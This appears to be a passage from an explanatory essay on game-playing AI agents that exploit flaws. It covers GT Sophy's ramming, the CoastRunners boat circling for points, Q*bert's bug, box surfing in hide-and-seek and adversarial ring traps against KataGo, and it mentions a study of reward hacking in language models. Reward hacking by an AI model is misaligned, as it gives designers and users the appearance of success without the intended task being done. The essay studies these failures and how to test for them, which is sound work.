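In the passing example, suppose the designer allows contact in 25% of chances to pass, and η is 2. The weight starts at zero, so the agent rams every time and the contact rate is 100%. The weight rises by 2 × 0.75 to 1.5, then to 3. The agent now prefers clean passes, contact falls to 20%, and the weight drops by 0.1 at each adjustment. Once the weight falls below 2.5, the agent rams again and the weight jumps back up. The program thus finds the edge of the useful range, so nobody has to guess it.

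Limits also have a weakness, because the agent will use all the contact they allow if that increases its reward. Passing cleanly at every chance would give a contact rate of 20%, which is below the designer's limit of 25%. The best policy therefore rams at one chance in 16 and passes cleanly at the others, which raises the contact rate to exactly 25%. If the limit were 10%, the best policy would pass cleanly half the time and stay behind the other half. The designer therefore has to choose a limit that would be acceptable even if the agent reached it.

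When an agent is slow to learn to meet a limit, that limit's weight can grow so large that training becomes unstable. Roy and colleagues therefore scaled the weights for the limits and the main reward so that they always add up to one. With many limits, this can leave almost no weight for the main task, so they also made success at the task a requirement. They tested the approach in two game-like environments and say it can satisfy many more limits at once.

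Setting the penalty weights automatically would have saved Sony AI some guesswork but would not have closed the loophole. If the program's rule for assigning blame is faulty, an agent can stay under a 1% limit on blameworthy collisions and still ram people in ways the rule misses. Limits help a designer who can recognise the unwanted behaviour but doesn't know how heavily to punish it.

### Adjusting a finished driver, or automating its reward

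Retraining GT Sophy for each change in style is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to adjust an agent that already drives well. *Residual-MPPI* (2024) adds a planner to the trained policy. Before each move, the planner predicts where various short sequences of actions would lead and chooses among them. It can keep most of GT Sophy's driving while favouring a new aim, such as staying on the course or driving more conservatively. Sony AI reports in *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* that the method needed as few as 100 laps of data, compared with 80,000 for an alternative that trains an adjustment to the policy.

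At two minutes a lap, a single car takes a little over three hours to drive 100 laps and 111 days to drive 80,000. Sony AI could split the 80,000 laps among 200 cars on ten consoles and finish in about 13 hours, so the time saved would matter more to a smaller studio. But the planner needs a good prediction of how the car will respond, and it has to do extra calculations during the race. Somebody must also still express the new aim as a number, which leaves room for the same kind of loophole.

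In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the whole reward. The user describes the desired driving in ordinary language, and the model writes several reward functions as code. The system trains an agent with each of the most promising ones. A second model compares videos of the agents in pairs and picks the better driver. The system combines these choices into a ranking, a person comments on the top-ranked agent, and the language model uses the comments to write the next set of rewards.

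Training takes a lot of computation, so the system tries to discard bad rewards beforehand. It checks whether each new reward ranks earlier pieces of driving in the same order as the video model did. A reward that matches 80 of the model's 100 earlier choices scores (2 × 80 − 100)/100 = 0.6, on a scale from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The system uses only the highest-scoring rewards for training.

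Ma and colleagues report that the system produced drivers competitive with GT Sophy, and new styles of driving. This suggests that a studio might not need years of experience with rewards to train a strong agent. But the experiments used one car on one track, and one of the researchers provided all the human comments. The team also worked to name and explain the game's data so that the language model could interpret it. A full training run for GT Sophy takes about ten days on one powerful GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4s. Each trial agent trained for a fifth of that time, or about two days.

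The two models they used, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well write better rewards. The system would still need a reliable way to judge the resulting agents, and the video model now does part of that job, which Polyphony's players did in 2021. If it mistakes an illegal block for skilful defence, it will prefer the agent that blocks, and the filter will then favour rewards that encourage more blocking.

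### Would another studio have caught it?

Sony AI learned how bad the problem was because skilled people raced against the agent. Sony AI couldn't have seen it from the reward, since a shove that escaped the penalty counted as a successful pass. Races between copies of GT Sophy might not have revealed it either. Wurman and colleagues found that eight copies could get through the first chicane at Sarthe fairly smoothly, but that starts against human drivers were always chaotic.

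The team still relied on human judgement after the July event. It saved thousands of policies during training and filtered them by lap time, collisions and how often they left the course. It then tested the remaining policies on particular skills, and a committee chose the most promising to race each other. Polyphony's test drivers raced the finalists, and their opinions influenced the choice. One of the paper's reviewers objected that the project seemed to use human expertise everywhere. The team replied that this was necessary because nobody had a precise definition of sportsmanship. Polyphony's experts also judged version 2.0, telling Sony AI when a behaviour was unacceptable so that the researchers could trace it to a term in the reward.

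A studio without expert testers would probably have noticed the ramming. The game records every contact, so a developer could count collisions without using the faulty rules about blame, and any player can tell when another car has shoved them off the road. A studio that ran only a few tests could still miss it. If an agent rams someone in one race out of 20, ten test races have a 60% chance of containing no ramming. A thousand automated races would include ramming in about 50. Sony AI eventually ran automated tests on more than 1,000 PlayStations in parallel, which few studios could match.

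Illegal blocking would have been easier to miss, because it may involve no contact and some defence is a normal part of racing. A casual tester might conclude that the agent was simply a better driver.

A less experienced team could also have raised the penalty for ramming until the collisions stopped, which could have made the agent too timid. A test that counts only collisions would not detect this, because an agent that pulled over and let everyone pass would get a perfect score. After the July defeat, Sony AI added tests for timidity, including one that checked whether the agent braked when a rival tried to pass.

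## What do the best-known research examples of AI exploiting games show?

GT Sophy learned to ram other cars because its reward described good driving poorly. Researchers had seen a similar failure in another racing game five years earlier. They have also trained agents that exploited a bug in a game's code, an error in its simulated physics or a blind spot in another player. Each agent benefited in a way nobody had planned, but the flaws were in different places and needed different repairs.

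### A badly chosen score: *CoastRunners* (2016)

In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, people try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but they score points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent that researchers trained with this score as its reward, assuming the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

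The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a normal race takes two minutes and passes 20 targets worth 50 points each, for a total of 1,000. Circling through three targets takes 15 seconds and earns 150 points, so two minutes of circling earns 1,200. A finishing bonus of more than 200 points would make racing the better choice. But if the agent could circle for four minutes, it would earn 2,400 points, and the bonus would have to exceed 1,400.

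The problem was obvious to anyone watching the boat but could not be detected from the score alone. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing, where this agent's score would have ranked it above people.

In OpenAI's own account, the points came from the game itself, and the mistake was the researchers' rather than the game designers'. The researchers treated the score as a full description of the task, but it worked for people because they already knew that the point of a race is to finish it. DeepMind (2020) later described the case differently, as an example of a faulty shaping reward, which is an extra reward that guides an agent towards its real goal.

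OpenAI suggested training the agent to copy human players, most of whom would try to finish, or asking people to judge some of its attempts. OpenAI thought a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough. Polyphony's players gave this kind of feedback on GT Sophy.

### A bug in the program: *Q\*bert* (2018)

In *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, changing their colour and avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents to maximise their scores in this and seven other Atari games. They used an evolution strategy, an alternative to the usual reinforcement learning algorithms. At each step, the program made 798 slightly altered copies of a neural network, had each copy play the game once, and combined the 50 best into the next version.

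One agent finished the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers didn't know, the game did not advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms began to blink and the agent's score rose rapidly, reaching nearly a million points before the time limit.

The trick was unreliable. The same network, tested 30 times from slightly different starting conditions, scored just under a million points in eight games and got a low score in the other 22. Its average of 263,242 points comes almost entirely from those eight games, and almost none of the individual scores were near it. Two other training runs with the same settings produced agents that averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points.

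The researchers also found an agent that exploited *Q\*bert* without any apparent bug. It collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. When an enemy came close, the agent jumped off the pyramid and the enemy followed it down. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points to win the life back, so it could repeat the cycle. This was easier to learn because each training game continued after the agent's first death. Like the boat's circles, this loop followed the game's rules as written but left out the part that people care about, which here was completing the level.

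Chrabaszcz and colleagues noticed both behaviours by watching the agents play. They listed the million-point bug among the achievements of their method, which had reached "unprecedented" scores. They were comparing algorithms by score, and the agent scored very well. A studio that wanted an automated player to test its second level would have learned about the bug from the same agent, but nothing else useful.

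### A flaw in the physics: hide-and-seek (2019)

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) built a hide-and-seek game in a physics simulator. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers shared an arena with boxes and ramps, which they could move or lock in place. Hiders got a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. Seekers got the opposite. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

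The reward didn't depend on using boxes or ramps, but both teams learned to use them. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters out of boxes. After 100 million, the seekers used ramps to get over the walls. Ten million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building. The researchers expected this to be the final stage.

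After around 380 million games, the seekers found another way in. They dragged a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the program allowed this whether or not they were touching the ground. An agent that gripped the box beneath it could therefore move the box along with itself, which a person standing on a crate can't do.

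The hiders responded by locking the boxes as well, but teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all, and the hiders' average reward kept falling.

Agents found other errors too. Packt Hub reports that hiders removed ramps from the arena by exploiting a fault in how the simulation handled contact between objects, and that seekers launched themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. Some hiders took a box and kept running. To discourage this, the researchers changed the reward, subtracting 10 points from any agent that went too far outside the play area.

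The seekers found the hiders, as they were supposed to, so their reward measured the right thing and the flaw was in the physics. Baker and colleagues presented surfing as one of six stages of increasingly complex strategy, but also listed it with the unwanted behaviours that future environments should prevent.

A surprising strategy isn't always an exploit. In another version of the game, the hiders had to protect scattered food, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation time and walled them in with boxes. The strategy was "completely surprising" to the researchers, but it broke no law of physics and achieved the hiders' goal.

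Surfing also took so long to appear that someone who stopped training at 200 million games would have concluded that the arena was sound. It depended on variety too, because agents learned to surf only in versions with randomly placed walls. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* reports that the researchers hadn't known their environment supported some of these strategies.

### A weakness in another player: KataGo (2022)

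In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program that learned through self-play, is far stronger than the best humans under normal conditions. It also searches through possible future positions before each move, and it plays better the more positions it examines.

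In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but had no access to the network's weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo used, a few stray enemy stones kept most of its territory from counting. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

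The researchers trained a new adversary the same way against this protected version of KataGo, and it found a much more serious weakness. The adversary builds a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones. It then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until a move or so before it loses the ring.

This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, which is already enough to make it stronger than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The researchers also let KataGo examine a billion continuations in five positions where it had made its losing mistake, and it chose a losing move in all five.

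The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but almost anyone who knows Go can beat the adversary. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked among beginners after more than 2,300 public games on a Go server. Elo ratings can't describe this, because they would rank a player who beats a champion above a novice.

Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on a single GPU, but a person could learn its method by studying its games. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, did so. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes Pelrine as a very strong amateur but not a professional. Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the highest-ranked KataGo bot on the server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a professional would practically never lose to anyone.

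A match in July 2026 shows how large that advantage is. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one after receiving two extra stones. Shin had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and the game was mostly a struggle over territory with no great battle in the middle. The comparison is rough because the versions of KataGo differed, but the best human needed a head start to win with good Go, while an amateur who knew the trick could give KataGo a head start and still win.

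Wang and colleagues were looking for a flaw in KataGo, unlike the people who trained the boat or the *Q\*bert* agent. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years, and as far as the researchers knew, none had exploited this weakness.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer, David Wu, explained in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, so KataGo gets little practice with them, and what it learns about other fights doesn't transfer well enough. He added that rings come in a huge number of varieties, which differ in size, what is inside them and how much room each side has.

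From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games began from positions with a ring trap under way, so that it could practice against the attack. This stopped the original adversary almost completely. But after further training, the adversary learned a variation of the trap and won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. For nine rounds, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. They also built a new Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the vulnerability.

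| Defended program | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
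| New type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The attack that won 81% of its games against KataGo after nine rounds won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. But none of the defences made the program safe, and several of the attacks took far less computation to train than the program they beat. The "gift" attack took 6% as much.

By 2024, training on examples of the trap had repeatedly failed to fix the problem, and a new type of network had fallen for the same trap. These results changed how researchers saw the original case, because in 2022 it was reasonable to hope that a few examples would be enough or that one type of network had caused the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program that only plays its equal may never need to learn about rings. They think a large enough collection of attacks might still protect a Go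 program, but over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

### The right reward and the wrong goal: CoinRun (2021)

The CoinRun agents did not exploit anything. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a simple game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, as the designers intended. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right.

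The agents learned to play these levels well. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, agents often ran past it to the end of the level because they had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

No amount of extra training on the original levels would have corrected this. On those levels, a policy that seeks the coin and a policy that seeks the right-hand wall behave identically, so their expected reward J(π) is the same. Even a little variety in the coin's position would make training slightly favor the policy that seeks the coin. For example, suppose the coin is somewhere else in 2% of the levels, and a policy that heads for the wall misses it in 80% of those. That policy loses 0.02 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.16 points per level on average.

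Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became less common as they placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within only the last 20% of the training level was enough for agents to learn to find it anywhere.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes another solution, in which an agent trained only with the coin on the right kept learning in the new levels without any reward and pursued the coin correctly. This shows that the original training contained enough information to find the right goal, at least for an agent that could also learn from the new levels, which a frozen policy cannot do.

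Unlike the boat's failure, which raised its score, the CoinRun agents' failure lowered their scores, so a developer who monitors rewards would notice it as soon as the coin moved, but not before. Langosco and colleagues noticed it because they had built the new levels to look for it.

KataGo's weakness resembles that of the CoinRun agents. In both cases, the reward was correct but training left out the situations that mattered. Wu explains that the "gift" attack on KataGo depends on a rule against repeating an earlier board position, which affects the right move in fewer than one position in a thousand. KataGo receives information about this rule as an input, but in these positions its predictions don't change when the rule does. It had learned to ignore a rule that almost never mattered, much as the CoinRun agents had learned to ignore the coin.

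### Which part needs repair?

Sorting the cases by the location of the flaw is useful because it points to the repair:

| Where the flaw was | Example | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| The score | The boat's circles, GT Sophy's ramming | The reward |
| The game's code | *Q\*bert*'s blinking platforms | The bug |
| The simulated physics | Box surfing | The rules of movement |
| Another player | KataGo's rings | That player's training |
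| The range of training levels | CoinRun | The levels |

The boundaries aren't perfectly sharp. For instance, the first trick against KataGo exploited both a flaw in KataGo's judgement and an unusual way of counting territory. Researchers can also address one flaw by changing something else, as Baker and colleagues did when they used a penalty to keep hiders inside the arena.

Only the agents in the first row were clearly reward hacking. KataGo's adversary was supposed to win, and it did so with legal moves. Exploiting the *Q\*bert* bug counts as reward hacking if the task was to play *Q\*bert*, but not if it was to score points. Describing all five cases as "AI cheating at games" therefore groups together agents whose designers had made quite different mistakes and agents whose designers had made none.

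### Why a list of failures can't give a rate

Most people meet these cases in collections, the best known of which is Victoria Krakovna's *Specification gaming examples in AI*. It combines several earlier lists with reader submissions. Krakovna looks for solutions that literally satisfy the stated objective but don't solve the problem its designer intended. Entries must clearly be hacks, "not just suboptimal solutions". The boat fits this definition easily, but CoinRun does not because its agents failed to satisfy the stated objective in the new levels.

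That rule makes the list more useful, but it also excludes most of the ways an agent can fail. The *Q\*bert* researchers also reported some of these failures. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, most of their agents dived to the bottom and fired left and right until they ran out of oxygen and died. In the driving game *Enduro*, agents stayed in the middle of the road and kept bumping into the car in front. These failures are much less entertaining than the million-point bug, but they were much more common in the experiment. One of the 24 final agents in the main comparison for this method exploited the bug.

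A case therefore has to pass several filters before it reaches the list. An agent has to fail in a striking way, someone has to notice and decide to write about it, and then someone has to submit it. The number of entries is roughly

entries = training runs × share with a striking exploit × chance that it gets onto the list

and the list gives only the number on the left. Eighty entries could come from 1,000 training runs, if 10% produced an exploit and 80% of those were reported. They could equally come from a million runs, if 0.1% produced an exploit and 8% of those were reported. The first rate is a hundred times the second.

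Publicity affects the last term. Krakovna noted in a comment on the Alignment Forum copy of the list that recent attention had brought in a number of new submissions. Growth in the list after publicity therefore isn't evidence that agents have started to misbehave more often. Famous cases can also appear in several collections. The AI Incident Database, which records harms and failures involving AI, also lists the *CoastRunners* boat. It classifies the case as occurring after deployment, although it was a laboratory experiment with no customers.

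Uneventful results are less likely to circulate. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, built to study how models learn to hack their rewards. The team found it harder than expected to get models to do this through reinforcement learning, and one family of models learned it much less readily than another. Such results wouldn't appear in a list of exploits, but they are needed to estimate how common exploits are.

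To measure how often agents exploit games, researchers would have to choose the games and training methods in advance, define what counts as an exploit, and report every run, including those where the agent played normally or badly. The list is better suited to showing what can go wrong. One well-documented case of a boat-racing agent is enough to show that an agent can beat human scores without finishing the race, and developers can search the entries for flaws to test for.

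## Which of these examples apply to commercial games?

The agents in the research cases found their exploits in laboratories, where no customers had to play against them. A learned opponent could also bring an exploit into a commercial game, but only under certain conditions:

1. Training maximises a score that differs from what the designers want.
2. The opponent's actions can reach the flaw.
3. The opponent gets enough trials to find it.
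4. Testers miss the result, or see it and accept it.
5. The flaw survives later updates.

Players meet the exploit if the first four conditions hold, and the fifth determines how long it lasts. Many of the constraints that keep learned opponents rare also remove one of these conditions:

| Condition | What removes or weakens it |
|---|---|
| The score differs from the intent | Hand-written rules, which need no training |
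| Actions can reach the flaw | Giving the policy a narrow job or ruling out some actions |
| Enough trials | The cost of training, slow games, and freezing the policy at release |
| Testers miss or accept it | Playtesting for fun and readability |
| It survives updates | Patches and retraining |

Hand-written rules give the most complete protection, because without training there is no score to exploit. A planner is the closest to an exception, since it can combine actions in a way its developers didn't expect. But it relies on the developers' descriptions of those actions, so it can't discover a bug that the descriptions leave out.

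Giving a network a narrow task also limits which bugs it can exploit. The networks in *Supreme Commander 2* control only how a platoon responds to the enemies it meets, so they could not have exploited a bug in construction.

Some exploits take a very large number of trials to find. The hide-and-seek agents began box surfing after about 380 million games. If each game took a minute, a studio running 1,000 copies at normal speed would need almost nine months to play that many. The engineer who told Jacob and colleagues about collecting five samples a second would never have reached that number. Slow training therefore protects against such exploits, but this protection is weakening because faster and cheaper training gives an opponent more chances to find exploits as well as good tactics.

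Playtesting can remove an exploit that nobody has recognised as one. If an enemy floats over a wall, testers don't need to know the cause to report that it ruins the fight.

### How the research cases carry over

| Research case | Scripted opponent | Learned opponent in development | Frozen policy after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boat's circles | Can't discover them | Can, if the score rewards them | Repeats them if testers let them through |
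| *Q\*bert*'s bug | May trigger it by accident | Can learn to trigger it | Repeats it, and players may copy it |
| Box surfing | Can't discover it | Can, with enough trials | Repeats it until a patch changes the physics |
| KataGo's rings | Has weak spots too | Can learn to resist the ones that training exposes | Players can find new ones |
| CoinRun | May have rules that fail on a new map | Looks fine on the training maps | May pursue the wrong goal on a new map |

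GT Sophy's ramming is the closest commercial parallel to the boat. It met the first three conditions in a real commercial game, and customers never saw it because Polyphony's players raced against the agent first.

After release, a frozen policy may trigger a bug that never came up in training, but it can't learn to do so more often. Players keep learning after release, and they play far more matches than testers. Suppose a weak spot in the policy shows up once in 100,000 matches. Testers who play 5,000 matches have about a 5% chance of seeing it, but it would have appeared about 5,000 times in the 500 million matches that people have played against Shūkai. A player who records it can then teach other players how to exploit it.

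KataGo's weakness is therefore the most relevant case for released games, where customers can exploit an opponent's weaknesses as KataGo's adversary did. Scripted opponents are just as exploitable, as the players who hid from the giant boss monster showed. The main difference is in how the opponents are fixed, because retraining a learned opponent against one trick may leave it vulnerable to a variation, as happened with KataGo.

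The CoinRun example is most relevant when a studio changes its game. Suppose a guard was trained on maps where the vault was always in the north-east corner. On a new map, it might defend that corner while the player robs the vault somewhere else. A scripted guard can avoid this mistake by reading the vault's position from the map's data.

Imitation learning is harder to classify because it copies players instead of maximising a score in the game. If the owner of a *Killer Instinct* shadow relies on a bug, the shadow may use the bug against other people, even though it didn't discover the bug itself. The Drivatars' unexpected shortcuts in *Forza Horizon 2* come close to a learned exploit in a released game, but the developers welcomed them.

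A policy that keeps learning after release is the riskiest design under these conditions, because it gets unlimited trials after testing has ended.

### Why a clean record proves little

Famous research cases can't show how often agents exploit games, and a shortage of famous commercial cases can't show that learned opponents are safe. The number of known incidents is roughly

incidents = learned opponents released × chance that an exploit gets past testing × chance that someone recognises and reports it

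and all three numbers may be small. Suppose 20 games had shipped learned opponents and none had caused a reported incident. If each had a 5% chance of causing one, there would still be a 36% chance of seeing none. Even a 14% chance per game would be just about compatible with the clean record, at the usual 95% level of confidence.

A list of incidents that reached customers also leaves out failures that heavy testing caught during development. It wouldn't include GT Sophy's ramming, for example, which counts as a failure in a list of research cases. A clean record would therefore be better evidence of good testing than of reliable agents, and a studio that skipped the testing couldn't rely on it.

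People can also make the opposite mistake and blame learning for something else. Two well-known stories about commercial games did this.

### The *Elite Dangerous* "superweapons"

In 2016, players of the space game *Elite Dangerous* encountered computer-controlled ships with impossible weapons. An update had just improved the ships' AI and introduced modified weapons, which some of these ships carried. Digital Spy's *Elite's AI created super weapons to hunt down players* (2016) attributed the weapons to the AI, and the AI Incident Database includes the article.

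Frontier Developments' first explanation was easy to misread. In *NPC AI update*, the company blamed a networking problem that "allowed the NPC AI to merge weapon stats and abilities", although it also joked that the AI had not become sentient.

Mark Allen, the programmer who fixed the bug, explained it more fully in the forum thread *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug*. Each weapon has 40 to 50 values, such as its range and rate of fire, and a pointer that the program uses to find them. When a computer-controlled ship moved out of one player's range, another player's machine could take control of it. A particular sequence of events during this handover left the pointer aimed at a different weapon's values. A railgun might then use the values of a "slugshot", which fires 12 shots at once, and fire 12 railgun shots instead. In Allen's tests, one huge plasma weapon fired on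 every frame because it had the values of a beam laser. The values always belonged to some real weapon, so they passed the program's error checks.

This was an ordinary programming error. The ships had no score to maximise and did not choose or design their weapons. The error affected only computer-controlled ships because players never hand over control of their own ships. The explanation was public by 1 June 2016, when a player copied it into the thread *Adjustment to NPC weapon configuration* (2016), but the database records the more exciting version.

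The bug still shows how a flaw can get past testers. One player who tried the update before release wrote that they had mostly played alone or in a private group and hadn't looked for fights. According to Allen, the bug required a second player's machine, so nobody playing alone could have found it.

### The *Quake III* bots that made peace

*Quake III Arena* (1999) is a shooter in which players fight each other or bots. According to PCR's *Game's bots evolved to do absolutely nothing after four years* (2013), someone claimed on the message board 4chan to have left 16 bots fighting on a server in 2007. Four years later, the bots were supposedly standing still, and each had built up 512 megabytes of learned tactics. *Did AI robots from Quake III Arena video game bring about world peace?* (Crookes, 2013) adds that when the player shot one bot, the bots all ran for their weapons and killed him,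 then left each other alone.

The Quake III Arena bots could not have learned this. Their programmer, van Waveren, writes in his thesis, *The Quake III Arena Bot* (2001), that the bot characters "do not change during gameplay". A bot is equally skilled every time someone plays against it. It chooses items and weapons with hand-built formulas that score each option, and van Waveren explains why he preferred these to neural networks.

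The thesis does describe a form of automatic tuning. Developers can make bots fight duels at high speed, average the numbers in two successful bots' formulas, change the result slightly at random, and give it to a less successful bot. This could lead bots to favour an overpowered weapon, but only by changing how much they prefer each weapon or item. Developers do this tuning beforehand, not while a server is running.

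It would also be strange for the bots to learn to stop fighting, because a player wins an ordinary match by killing the most opponents. The first bot to break the truce would have taken the lead.

Crookes asked Graeme Devine, one of the game's designers, who thought a rounding error might eventually make bots stand around. Computers often store numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so large numbers lose their fine detail. For example, if a game counted seconds in the common 32-bit format, after four years its clock could move only in eight-second steps, which are too coarse for a bot to time a half-second reaction. Devine suggested that the bots might have been "blind" rather than peaceful, but they killed the player, which doesn't fit that explanation well.

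HuffPost UK's *'Quake 3 Arena' Bots Evolve World Peace After Four-Year War* traces the story to a "mysterious message board thread", and none of these articles reports anyone repeating the experiment or examining the files. That is too weak to show that the bots stopped fighting, and the thesis is strong evidence that even if they did, they hadn't learned to.

### Testers that look for exploits

During development, studios may want an agent to find as many exploits as possible. They can give a playtesting agent a crude reward, a wide choice of actions and millions of trials, because only the people who will fix the exploits see them.

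In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues at Electronic Arts showed why a scripted tester may not be enough. They built a small test level in which one wall was visible but not solid. A scripted agent followed the game's navigation mesh, a map of where characters are meant to walk, and went around the wall. A learned agent, which earned reward for moving towards a goal and lost the same amount for moving away, soon learned to walk through the wall.

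In another level, Bergdahl and colleagues hid five places where a player would get stuck. They marked where learned agents ran out of time, and the marks clustered in all five places. The training setup handled about 30,000 actions a second, roughly as many as 3,000 human players would make. Even so, they recommend learned testers as a supplement to scripted ones, whose behaviour is easier to predict and reproduce.

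An agent that plays well can be a poor tester, because it settles on one good route and stops exploring. *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2021) therefore rewarded agents for novelty. For example, an agent might earn 1/√n for its nth visit to a place. The first visit would earn 1 and the hundredth only 0.1, so the agent would do better to go somewhere new. *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues, 2025) found that several curious agents working together covered more of a 3D game in less time than a single agent.

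Bugs in an unfinished game can disrupt the training of curiosity-driven agents. *Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (2025) avoids this by using agents already trained in a controlled environment.

Wuji, a game-testing system from the Chinese company NetEase, trains agents both to win and to explore. An agent has to make progress to reach the later parts of a game, and it has to explore to find bugs there. Wuji balances these aims by using reinforcement learning to train the agents and an evolutionary algorithm to select and vary them. The paper *Wuji* (2019) reports tests on one simple game and two commercial ones, in which the system found three previously unknown bugs that the developers confirmed.

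A tester also needs some way to recognise a bug. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), Wuji's developers based its checks on 1,349 real bugs. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) lists the four kinds of bug Wuji checks for: crashes, places where the agent gets stuck, logical errors such as impossible states, and poor balance. A program can easily detect a crash, but a trick that wins too often may look just like good play.

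Game developers have doubted whether such research would help them. In *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* (2022), one objected to experiments that used bugs the researchers had chosen beforehand: "You don't want to find the bugs you already know about". Wuji partly overcomes this objection because it found new bugs, though only three.

### Six ways past a hockey goalkeeper

A more recent tester from Electronic Arts looks for exploits against a computer opponent, as KataGo's adversary did. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents to score against the goalkeeper in a development version of *EA SPORTS NHL 26*. The agents used a human player's controls and acted only once every five frames, so that people could copy any exploit they found.

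Ordinary reinforcement learning kept finding the same two tricks. In 20 separate training runs, nine agents learned one kind of shot from the left and 11 learned another from the right. Developers would have had to fix both before the agents were likely to find anything else.

The researchers therefore trained agents one after another and gave each no reward for repeating an earlier agent's trick. A goal counted as a repeat if it used the same type of shot from within two metres of the earlier agent's average position. On a single PC, ten rounds took 14 hours and produced ten different ways to score. A run of 30 rounds took 48 hours, but only three of its last 11 agents found a new method that scored at least 10% of the time.

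When the researchers first showed their results to the game's developers, six of the methods matched exploits that human testers had already found in hours-long sessions. Nobody had planted these bugs or told the agents about them, so this is a better test than the ones developers had criticised.

Some agents scored without shooting, which surprised the researchers. Their program recorded an agent's method only when the agent took a shot, so it did not record these goals.

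People still have to decide which methods are exploits and which are just good hockey, and they have to check the repairs. Different runs find different tricks, so an exploit may be missing from the next run by chance, even if the repair failed. Testing the old agent again isn't conclusive either, because any small change in the goalkeeper's behaviour can make the agent fail.

### Language models as testers

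Language models can test a game without being trained on it. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) describes Buddy, a system from the studio Riot Games that connects an ordinary language model to a game. The model receives information about its surroundings, sends commands such as "talk to this character", and files a report when something seems wrong.

Maniar and Banatt tested Buddy in an unpublished role-playing game, so the models couldn't have read a guide to it. They prepared 48 quests, each in a normal version and a version with a planted bug. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each found 31 of the 48 bugs. A second language model with access to the game's code confirmed 66 of Astra's 67 reports and couldn't confirm or rule out the other. Astra also found 11 bugs that nobody had planted.

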